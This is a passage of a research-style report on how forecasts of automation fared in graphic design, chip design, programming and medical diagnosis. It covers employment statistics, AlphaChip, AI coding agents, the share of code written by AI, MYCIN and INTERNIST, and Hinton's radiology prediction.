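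Pay is weaker evidence. The median rose 2.7 per cent in the year to May 2025, about as fast as prices, and fell 1.2 per cent over the decade after inflation. A stable median can hide losses, because the typical pay of the remaining designers rises when firms dismiss or stop hiring junior ones.

### Why the freelance and official figures conflict

A household survey gives a more favourable picture than employers' figures. Data USA's *Graphic designers*, which uses Census Bureau data, reports 261,527 graphic designers in 2018 and 278,467 in 2024, a rise of 6.5 per cent in the years when freelance demand fell. However, the 2024 figure has a margin of error of about 13,000 either way. If the 2018 figure has the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 18,000, which is larger than the rise.

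The sources also measure different things. People report their own occupation in the census survey, so it still counts a freelancer whose commissions have halved as a graphic designer. It also counts a designer who has lost a salaried job and started freelancing, but the employer survey does not. A freelance platform records paid work directly, but only work done through that platform, and its customers and freelancers live all over the world. None of these sources tracks individual designers as they move from one kind of work to another.

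In 2024 the Bureau's wider count, which includes the self-employed, was 265,900, while the employer survey found 214,260. The two figures come from different programmes, but the gap suggests that roughly a fifth of graphic designers worked for themselves. If all of them had lost 17 per cent of their work, the work of the whole occupation would have fallen by only about 3 per cent, so severe losses for freelancers could be almost invisible in the national total. The 2025 fall is therefore more notable, because it occurred among employees.

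The Bureau has mostly forecast slow growth for graphic designers. For 2016 to 2026 it expected growth of 5 per cent from 266,300, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Graphic Designers*, which would mean about 278,800 designers this year. The 2024 count was slightly below the 2016 figure, so this forecast will almost certainly miss. For 2022 to 2032 it expected 3 per cent growth and 22,800 openings a year, according to O*NET OnLine's *Arkansas Employment Trends*. For 2024 to 2034 it expected 2 per cent growth and 20,000 openings a year, of which only about 560 would come from growth and the rest from people leaving.

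Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum were more pessimistic. Its 2025 report ranked graphic designers eleventh among the jobs expected to decline fastest by 2030, but put designers of digital interfaces among the fastest-growing. The Bureau's and the Forum's forecasts for graphic designers can both be right only if numbers recover sharply after 2030.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics wrote in *Employment Projections* that generative AI may limit demand for some arts and design jobs. It kept its usual assumption of gradual change but warned that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

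## How far has the design of chips and programs been automated?

Automation has gone further in chip design and programming than in any other kind of design. A computer can test much of a chip or program before anyone makes or uses it. Software can simulate a circuit and compare its behaviour with what the engineer asked for, or run a new program on thousands of inputs, but no similar test can show whether a family will like living in a house.

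### How software took over the steps of chip design

Manufacturers print each layer of a chip by shining light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. In the 1960s and early 1970s, people drew the patterns by hand at hundreds of times their final size, cut them into red plastic film with knives, and shrank them photographically. The software that replaced this work step by step is called electronic design automation.

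Drawing was the first part of chip design to be automated. From about 1970, Applicon and Calma sold systems on which a drafter could trace a layout into a computer, copy a repeated part, and correct a mistake without cutting a new sheet. Chip factories still accept designs in GDSII, a file format that Calma introduced in 1978.

Layout checking was automated next. A factory sets a minimum width for wires and a minimum gap between them, and programs in the 1970s marked every place where a layout broke these rules. Other programs worked out which circuit a layout would form and compared it with the one the engineer had intended.

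Placing components and routing the wires between them is much like arranging rooms, with wire length instead of walking distance. Early programs that improved a layout by swapping components could get stuck, just as the room programs did. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published a remedy called simulated annealing. The program accepts every swap that lowers the cost, and it accepts a swap that raises the cost by Δ with probability

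*P* = e^(−Δ/*T*)

where *T* starts high and gradually falls, so that bad swaps become rare. In the four-room example, the swapping program got stuck at the order D, A, B, C, which costs 50. Swapping D and A adds only 1, and at *T* = 2 simulated annealing accepts that 61 per cent of the time. Swapping D with B then cuts the cost to 39, and swapping D with C reaches the minimum of 36.

Generating the circuit itself was the last step to be automated. By the late 1980s an engineer could describe in a language such as Verilog what a circuit should do at each tick of its clock, and a synthesis program would choose and connect the logic gates. One line that adds two 32-bit numbers becomes well over a hundred gates.

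### The silicon compilers of the 1980s

In 1979 David Johannsen, a student at the California Institute of Technology, described a "silicon compiler", a program that would turn a short description of a processor into a complete layout. He and his teacher Carver Mead helped found a company, Silicon Compilers, in 1981, and competitors followed. Promoters forecast, without giving a firm date, that engineers who knew what their product had to do but had never learned chip layout would design their own chips.

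The software worked, and Digital Equipment used it for part of the MicroVAX I, a small computer of the mid-1980s. But compiled layouts generally took up more space than a specialist's, which made the chips more expensive to manufacture. Mentor Graphics, a maker of design software, bought the company's successor in 1990. From 1985, non-specialists could also make custom circuits with chips from Xilinx, which buyers configured after manufacture by loading a file.

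Specialists kept their jobs because chips grew faster than the tools improved. In the late 1990s SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, estimated that the number of transistors one engineer could design was rising by about 21 per cent a year, while the number on a chip was rising by about 58 per cent. Over ten years, those rates would multiply an engineer's output by nearly 7 and the number of transistors on a chip by nearly 100, so a company that designed every transistor from scratch would need about 14 times as many engineers. Firms avoided most of that increase by reusing old circuit blocks and filling chips with memory, which repeats one small cell.

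A handful of people designed Intel's 4004 microprocessor of 1971, which had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion. At a thousand transistors per designer, Blackwell would have needed 208 million designers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count chip designers separately. Its nearest category, computer hardware engineers, had about 77,000 people in 2004 and about 84,000 in 2023. The occupation has not disappeared, but it has grown far more slowly than the industry's output.

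### Google's claim about floorplans

In floorplanning, engineers decide where a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, will go. In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could produce a floorplan in under six hours. They said its floorplans were as good as or better than those of human engineers, who needed months.

The system placed blocks on a grid one at a time. After the last block, it received a reward that was higher when the wires were shorter and the layout less crowded. It adjusted its choices over many attempts. To estimate a wire's length quickly, it drew the smallest rectangle around the points the wire had to connect and added the rectangle's width and height. Google also trained the system on earlier chips so that it would not start each new one from scratch.

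The dispute was about how well the rivals to Google's method performed. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, had written a favourable commentary on Google's paper for *Nature*, but later withdrew the commentary. He and his colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper and published code. In results they presented in 2023, simulated annealing and commercial software generally did as well as Google's method or better.

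Google's researchers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped the training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped the training too early, and tested the method on outdated chips. They also wrote that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used the system, by then named AlphaChip, in its most advanced chips.

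The critics then revised their study to address several of these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the latest release of Google's code, trained it both from scratch and from Google's starting point, and added modern test chips. They also strengthened the simulated-annealing program and measured finished layouts with commercial software. They still list the benefit of training on earlier chips and the method's performance on larger designs as unconfirmed.

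There is good evidence that AlphaChip produces usable floorplans, because Google uses them in its own chips and has a great deal to lose if they are bad. Google's claim that AlphaChip outperforms people is based on comparisons with its own engineers on its own processors, which outsiders cannot repeat. Outsiders also have not confirmed on public chips that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned version of simulated annealing, the 1983 method.

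### From a page of text to a layout

In 2026 AI agents began to carry out the whole sequence of chip design, from written description to layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word requirements document for a processor, and within twelve hours it produced several complete layouts without human help. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation and performed roughly like a low-cost Intel laptop chip from 2011. No factory could make that version, because the team used a model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process that university researchers had written for teaching and research.

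Critics suggested that the underlying AI models had seen public designs for similar processors in training. The team acknowledged that the first version reasoned poorly about a chip's overall organisation and needed a very precise specification. In May it published *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), which presents four more designs, including a chip for running AI models that the new version took 80 hours to design.

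*ChipOmni* (November 2026) describes an agent that completed three increasingly difficult design tasks without intervention. It first designed a minimal processor and a program to test it, then a faster processor that works on five instructions at once. Finally, it added memory, timers and connections to other devices around the faster processor. The finished layout covers 5.42 square millimetres and contains 224,181 logic cells. Checking software found no broken manufacturing rules and no mismatch between the layout and the circuit.

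Analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio, were slower to automate because small details of the layout change how they behave. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes agents that write programs to generate analog layouts, then simulate the results and revise them. A person set the specifications for three of the four circuits, and a supervising agent wrote the fourth. The supervising agent also checks each result independently instead of relying on the design agent's account. The researchers barred the agents from copying open-source designs and logged their web access, which partly answers the objection about training data.

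These chips are tiny by commercial standards. ChipOmni's cells probably contain a few million transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. Still, the silicon compiler's central promise, a complete layout from a short description, has come true about 45 years late. It is not clear that non-specialists can now design their own chips, as was also promised, because the first Design Conductor still needed a very precise specification.

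### Programming without programmers

Forecasts that programmers would become unnecessary are nearly as old as programming. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote each elementary instruction for a particular machine. "Automatic programming" then meant software that produced those instructions from something closer to mathematics or English. Programmers now call that software a compiler and consider using it ordinary programming.

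In November 1954 John Backus's team at IBM wrote that its planned language, FORTRAN, should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging" and more than halve the cost of solving a problem. FORTRAN came out in 1957. The team described one user who took a one-day course and wrote a program in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions, which the user thought would have taken three days to write by hand. Assuming eight-hour days, that is a sixfold gain, though the team chose the example. The program's first run gave a wrong answer, so the user still had to debug it.

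COBOL, which a committee of computer makers and users designed in 1959, extended the idea to business. Its statements look like English, as in ADD BONUS TO SALARY, and its backers hoped that managers could read programs and ordinary staff could write them. Instead, programming in COBOL became a specialist job. The statement is easy to write, but someone still has to work out what happens when an employee leaves mid-month or the bonus arrives after the tax year closes.

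The consultant James Martin made the most direct forecast in his 1982 book *Application Development Without Programmers*. He reasoned that computers were multiplying much faster than programmers, so people would have to put most computers to work at least partly without programmers. They would use query languages, report generators and other tools that let them state the result they wanted without spelling out the steps.

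Martin was largely right about users. Spreadsheets, more than the tools he favoured, let office workers build budgets, schedules and stock records that would once have required a programmer. In 2005 Christopher Scaffidi, Mary Shaw and Brad Myers of Carnegie Mellon University projected that over 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets or databases at work in 2012, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers. But the programming profession also grew, because organisations kept finding new needs for software that spreadsheets could not meet.

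### Brooks's forecast that nothing would give a tenfold gain

In 1986 Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, published "No Silver Bullet". He forecast that no single technique, technical or managerial, would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Few forecasts in this field are so clear about both size and date.

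Brooks based his prediction on a distinction between two kinds of difficulty. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages, slow machines and long waits for a test run. Essential difficulties are inherent in software. Programs are complex, they have to fit the arbitrary rules of other systems and institutions, their users keep demanding changes, and people can't see their structure the way they can see a building's.

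In writing a payroll program, typing the code, fixing a missing comma and waiting for the program to run are accidental work, while finding out that two pension schemes define "salary" differently and deciding how the program should handle this are essential. Brooks thought earlier advances had already removed most of the accidental work. He credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, the largest so far. Removing the remaining accidental work could bring a tenfold gain only if it made up at least nine-tenths of all the effort, which he did not believe.

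Brooks's forecast came true. By 1996 programmers had better languages, personal workstations and more reusable code, but nobody had shown a tenfold gain from any one of them. The forecast's best-known critic, the computer scientist David Harel, objected in 1992 that a decade was too short a period to judge by. He argued that the same essay, published in 1952, would have discouraged people just before a series of advances that together transformed programming. His objection applies to the lesson readers drew from the essay, since Brooks had limited his claim to one technique and one decade.

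Since then, the most serious test of the underlying argument has been coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier.

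| Measure | Level after adopting all three generations of AI tool, as a multiple of the level without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The three generations are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. Lines of code rose well over tenfold, but releases (versions issued for others to use) rose by only 30 per cent, as one would expect from Brooks's distinction. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the continued need for people to review changes and launch products, and estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that work.

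The work Brooks called essential may not resist automation for much longer. He had in mind tools that help people express a design they have already thought out, whereas an agent also makes many of the design decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Anthropic used another copy of Claude to judge success, so the success rates themselves are less certain than the increase. The company says Claude is still far behind skilled people in choosing which goals to pursue.

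### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure.

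The first claim was due to come true by 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the forecast, uses the interpretation most favourable to him, which counts only code merged into Anthropic's own projects. By that measure, AI wrote about half the code, and its share reached 90 per cent only in a minority of teams. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held for many teams but not uniformly.

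Anthropic's later claims should also be treated with caution. According to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding agent, said in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Four months later, Anthropic's own count was more than 80 per cent, up from the low single digits before the coding agent's launch in February 2025.

Outside Anthropic, AI's share of coding work varies widely. Google's figure comes from its chief executive, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), and covers code that engineers then approved. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives GitHub's own figures, and AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million important open-source projects. The company in the third row is a medium-sized software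 firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied in detail in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026).

| Code counted | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, October 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| New code at Google | 50%, autumn 2025 | 75%, April 2026 |
| Pull requests labelled as AI-written at one software firm | Near 0%, before June 2025 | About 90%, April 2026 |
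| Pull requests on GitHub that began with an agent's draft | 17%, March 2026 | Over 40%, September 2026 |
| Pull requests with an AI co-author in critical open-source projects | 2%, October 2025 | 10%, May 2026 |

The rows count different things, so the gaps between them are only approximate. A person may rewrite an agent's draft, and a developer who pastes in code from a chatbot may leave no trace. Still, AI laboratories and firms that strongly encouraged use of the tools clearly reached high shares first, and shared open-source projects were far behind.

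The forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole in September 2025. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025, a broader measure than code written by AI. Fourteen months after the forecast, Anthropic put the share of its own code at "more than 80" per cent but did not say it had reached 90. Even on the most generous reading, Amodei's forecast was therefore taking more than twice as long as he had predicted, unless the actual share at Anthropic was already 90 per cent.

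But Amodei was right about the direction, and the change was remarkably fast. At the end of 2024, AI supported the writing of about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Anyone who dismissed the forecast as hype in September 2025 and expected AI's share to stay low would have been further from the outcome than Amodei.

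In September 2025 Amodei complained that people thought his forecast had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". The complaint is fair, because his forecast was about who writes code and his listeners treated it as one about employment.

### What one firm got from doubling its output

The firm in He and colleagues' study made its own forecast in the form of a target. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

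The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the firm met its target in the tenth month. Some of that rise might have happened without AI. The researchers also compared developers with colleagues in the same month, and more cautiously estimated that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46.

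The researchers found few signs that staff had padded the count. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into pieces would have made it smaller. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The gain from adopting AI was about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 per cent in older ones, where the estimate could be due to chance. The result may therefore not apply to a bank or a government office that runs on decades-old programs.

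Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People increasingly approved changes without writing a comment. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which is reassuring, but it would not reveal a slow decline in how well people understand the code. The firm paid for unlimited use of the tools, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical company would get.

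*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a larger study, found smaller effects. It tracked 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 using data from a company that monitors engineering teams. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30 per cent and pull requests by 23 per cent. But the number of finished tasks, counted once the code was in use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer and more changes went back for correction.

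The gap between the two studies' results is smaller than it looks. Chen and Stratton measured the effect on a whole firm from the date it adopted the tools, counting staff who rarely used them, while He and colleagues followed each developer from first use at a firm that urged everyone to take part. Both studies end by April 2026, before the jump in agent-written pull requests on GitHub.

### The forecasts scored

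| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon-compiler promoters, early 1980s: non-specialists design chips | None | Partly, through configurable chips from 1985; agents produce small layouts from text in 2026 | Mechanism; timing cannot be scored |
| Backus's team, 1954: FORTRAN virtually eliminates coding and debugging | On release, 1957 | It removed most hand-written machine instructions, but not debugging | Scope |
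| COBOL's backers, 1959: business staff write programs | None | Specialists wrote nearly all of them | Scope |
| Martin, 1982: most computers work at least partly without programmers | None | True, mainly through spreadsheets and packaged software | Mechanism |
| Brooks, 1986: no single technique brings a tenfold gain | 1996 | None did | None |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | About half at Anthropic a month later, less in most other places | Timing |
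| Amodei, January 2026: AI does most or all of software engineering | Between July 2026 and January 2027 | AI writes most code at the leading laboratories; people still set goals and approve changes | Not yet due |

### Programmers' jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics separates computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into working code, from software developers, who also decide what the software should do. The table uses figures from the Bureau's handbook. In 2000 the Bureau called the developers "software engineers", and employers have since changed many job titles, so part of the shift comes from renaming.

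| Occupation | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 585,000 | 121,200 | −79% |
| Software developers | 697,000 | 1,693,800 | +143% |
| Both | 1,282,000 | 1,815,000 | +42% |

Employment of programmers fell, as it did for typesetters and drafters. Most of the decline came before AI could write useful code. Better languages, ready-made components and cheaper programmers abroad all contributed, and developers took over much of the coding. Combined employment of programmers and developers grew more than twice as fast as the American workforce.

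Evidence of AI's effect on these jobs is mixed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted coding agents. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent, so a serious loss of engineering jobs remains possible. Averages can also hide losses among particular groups. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found in 2025 that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, while older developers' employment held up. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of that fall.

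The Bureau projected that there would be 16 per cent more software developers and 6 per cent fewer programmers in 2034 than in 2024. It assumed that technology would change their work gradually, as it had assumed for drafters. The share of GitHub pull requests that began with an agent's draft more than doubled in six months.

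## Did computers replace doctors and radiologists?

Chip designers and programmers can usually test their work before anyone relies on it, but doctors often can't. A patient with a dangerous infection, for example, needs a drug before the laboratory has identified the cause. Forecasters still expected computers to do well at diagnosis, because much of it seemed to be matching symptoms against a large store of facts, and computers store facts well.

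According to the Hagley Library, computer-aided diagnosis was first demonstrated in 1957 at a laboratory of the electronics company RCA in Camden, New Jersey. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) describes the optimism that followed. Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell whose team tested a program on nearly 6,000 outpatients, believed by 1959 that a machine could carry out the whole process of interpreting symptoms. Another Cornell team worked on blood diseases, which suit a computer because diagnosing them follows a fairly logical sequence. By 1969 that team conceded that the most it could promise was a program that agreed with the textbooks.

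### Forecasts for 2000, 2012 and 2025

In a 1962 paper, Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer who worked for RCA, imagined a visit to a family doctor in 2012. His prediction centred on a diagnostic computer and an electronic record that followed each patient for life. The computer would save the doctor enough time to care for the whole person again. In *Electronics and Health Care Revisited*, Ackerman (2000) checked this prediction twelve years before the date Zworykin had chosen.

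Ackerman thought Zworykin had predicted the devices correctly, including better ways for surgeons to see inside the body, but had not foreseen surgical robots. Zworykin's main omission was the politics of health care. Several diagnostic programs were well known by 2000, but the profession treated them as assistants because it held that only a physician can make a diagnosis. Doctors also barely had time to diagnose, let alone care for the whole person.

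By 2012 about seven in ten office-based doctors in the United States kept some kind of electronic record. These records rarely followed a patient for life, and they increased the time doctors spent on documentation. Zworykin had also badly underestimated their size. His 1960 estimate for the medical records of everyone on Earth was 10¹³ bits, or about 3,300 bits (some 400 letters of text) for each of the three billion people then alive. A single modern PET scan can take 10⁸ bits.

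Zworykin did not expect computers to replace doctors, and complained that people thought he did. William Schwartz, a physician at Tufts University, predicted in *Medicine and the Computer* (1970) that by 2000 computers would extend doctors' intellectual work and "in some cases" largely replace it. Szolovits (2019), in *AI for the M.D.*, adds that Schwartz hoped medical schools would turn towards the social and psychological side of care. Szolovits concluded that hopes for smart medical technology had mostly gone unrealized.

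Jerrold Maxmen, also a physician, made the boldest forecast in his 1976 book *The Post-Physician Era*. According to McConnell's summary in *A 20–20 Vision* (1983), Maxmen predicted that in the twenty-first century computers would make every diagnosis, choose the treatment and estimate the patient's prospects. "Medics" with much less training would work beside them, and physicians would be obsolete within about fifty years. Maxmen thought doctors would help bring this about because they would not want to do work that a medic and a computer did better.

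McConnell assumed for the sake of argument that Maxmen was right, and concluded that medics or machines would take over nine of hospital pharmacists' ten clinical functions. The United States now has more than 300,000 pharmacists.

| Forecast | Due | Resolution criterion | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin, 1962: family doctors use a diagnostic computer and a lifelong electronic record | 2012 | Needs a share of doctors | Electronic records common but seldom lifelong; few doctors used diagnostic programs | Scope |
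| Schwartz, 1970: computers extend and partly replace doctors' intellectual work | 2000 | Leaves open how much | Little effect on diagnosis by 2000 | Timing, by more than 20 years |
| Maxmen, 1976: medics and computers replace physicians | About 2025 | Clear: hardly any practising physicians | About a million doctors in the US, more than twice as many as in 1976 | Wrong direction |

Maxmen was partly right about who would deliver care. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for fewer years than doctors, now number well over 400,000 in the United States, and many diagnose and prescribe. They began doing this work decades before computers could have guided them.

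### MYCIN and the meningitis test

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes how it stored medical knowledge as if-then rules. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as deciding whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment, by looking for rules whose "then" part would settle the question. It tried to establish the "if" parts of those rules using further rules, and asked the doctor when no rule helped.

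Each rule carried a number for the strength of its evidence. If two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

so strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 gave 0.76. The program accepted a conclusion once this number passed a threshold. A doctor could also ask why MYCIN wanted a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved.

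Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods picked from hospital files. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, an infectious-disease fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the ten recommendations for each case without knowing who had made them or that one came from a computer.

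| Source of the recommendation | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where it missed a treatable microbe, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. This is strong evidence that the program was about as good as specialists at this task, but weak evidence that it was better. The experts also agreed little, since the judges rejected even MYCIN's recommendations more than a third of the time. MYCIN prescribed fewer drugs than the hospital's doctors, who had given two or three drugs in eight of the cases, when one or none would have been enough in six of those.

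### INTERNIST and the whole of internal medicine

INTERNIST, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, covered over 500 diseases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) estimated in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* that building its knowledge base took fifteen person-years. For each disease, the team listed the possible findings and rated how strongly each one suggests the disease, from 0 to 5, and how often patients with the disease have it, from 1 to 5. The team also rated how much each finding needs an explanation, from 1 to 5.

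The program converted these ratings to points and added them up. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice scored 4 points, loss of appetite 1, a history of alcoholism 10, and the small spider-shaped blood vessels that liver disease can produce in the skin 10. If a patient had all four but no fever, which most people with the disease have, the program subtracted 15, leaving 10. It subtracted another 10 for a moderately important symptom that the disease couldn't explain.

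INTERNIST then compared the leading disease with its rivals, other diseases that explained much the same findings. It made a diagnosis only when the leader was at least 90 points ahead, and otherwise asked more questions. After each diagnosis, it set aside every finding that the disease explained and started again on the rest, so it could find several diseases in one patient. It could not reverse a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it.

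The Pittsburgh team tested INTERNIST on case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. In these conferences, an invited doctor reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the answer. The 19 test cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST got 25 right (58 per cent), compared with 28 (65 per cent) for the hospital's clinicians and 35 (81 per cent) for the invited doctors.

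This comparison favored INTERNIST, because the team had reviewed 42 cases and dropped the 23 whose diagnoses were not all in the program's knowledge base. A hospital can't turn away patients for that reason. Miller and colleagues judged that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It confused causes with effects, did not account for the order in which symptoms appeared, and could not assess a complicated illness as a whole.

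### Why doctors did not use the programs

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, although it had passed its test. Its builders explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, shows a user answering these questions one by one. On a busy day, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

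Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so they felt no need for advice, even though studies showed their choices could be better. Two of the MYCIN project's infectious-disease experts left Stanford, funding to add more diseases was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to a new design. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the system's knowledge badly out of date.

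The same group designed its next program, ONCOCIN, to fit the clinic's routine. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, where written protocols already supplied most of the rules. Doctors entered data on a screen that looked like their usual paper form, and a session took five to seven minutes. Stanford's cancer clinic put ONCOCIN into limited use in May 1981.

Halfway through the period his forecast covered, Schwartz revisited it with two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few programs, if any, were actively advising physicians. They blamed the programs' methods more than the terminals. The flow charts and formulas of the 1960s had worked only in very narrow areas. Rule-based programs recorded what experts did but not why, and as they grew, new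 rules clashed with old ones in ways their developers could not foresee. These programs had succeeded mostly outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults on telephone lines, where a mistake does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

Programs like INTERNIST, which matched patients to disease profiles, had trouble when a disease took an unusual form, changed over time or altered the course of another disease. Newer experimental programs reasoned about causes and could explain their conclusions in English, but they were too slow when they examined every case in depth. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits still thought useful programs were possible by 2000, but unlikely before then.

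Both explanations are partly right. A program that took an hour to consult would have failed even if it had reasoned better, and INTERNIST would still have been unreliable on a faster terminal. Legal responsibility, a question Yu and colleagues had left open, was another obstacle, because a doctor who followed a program's advice would still have had to answer for the result.

Computers took over one kind of diagnostic reading with little controversy. Electrocardiogram machines have printed automatic interpretations since the 1960s, and Greene and Lea note that people no longer consider this computer diagnosis. The task is narrow, the data come straight from the sensors, and the doctor gets the reading without asking for it.

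### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, which are digital files that computers can read directly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years. He also said "It might be 10 years", according to The New Republic, but most retellings omit this. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) dates the remark to November 2016, so the ten-year deadline has just passed.

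The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about what the technology would be able to do, and Hinton was an expert on that. The advice to stop training radiologists depended on a forecast of employment, and for that he also needed to know what they do all day, who pays them and how many scans doctors order. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he too found the argument compelling.

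The employment forecast failed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. Gans cites $520,000, probably for 2024, and says this was over 48 per cent higher than in 2015. After inflation, the increase was roughly a tenth. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before.

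Hospitals still can't find enough radiologists. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Technologists, who operate the scanners, are scarce too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports a shortfall of 600 technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area.

If training programmes had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking new radiology trainees in 2017, the first missing class would have been that of 2022. With around 1,100 trainees a year, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, does know at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

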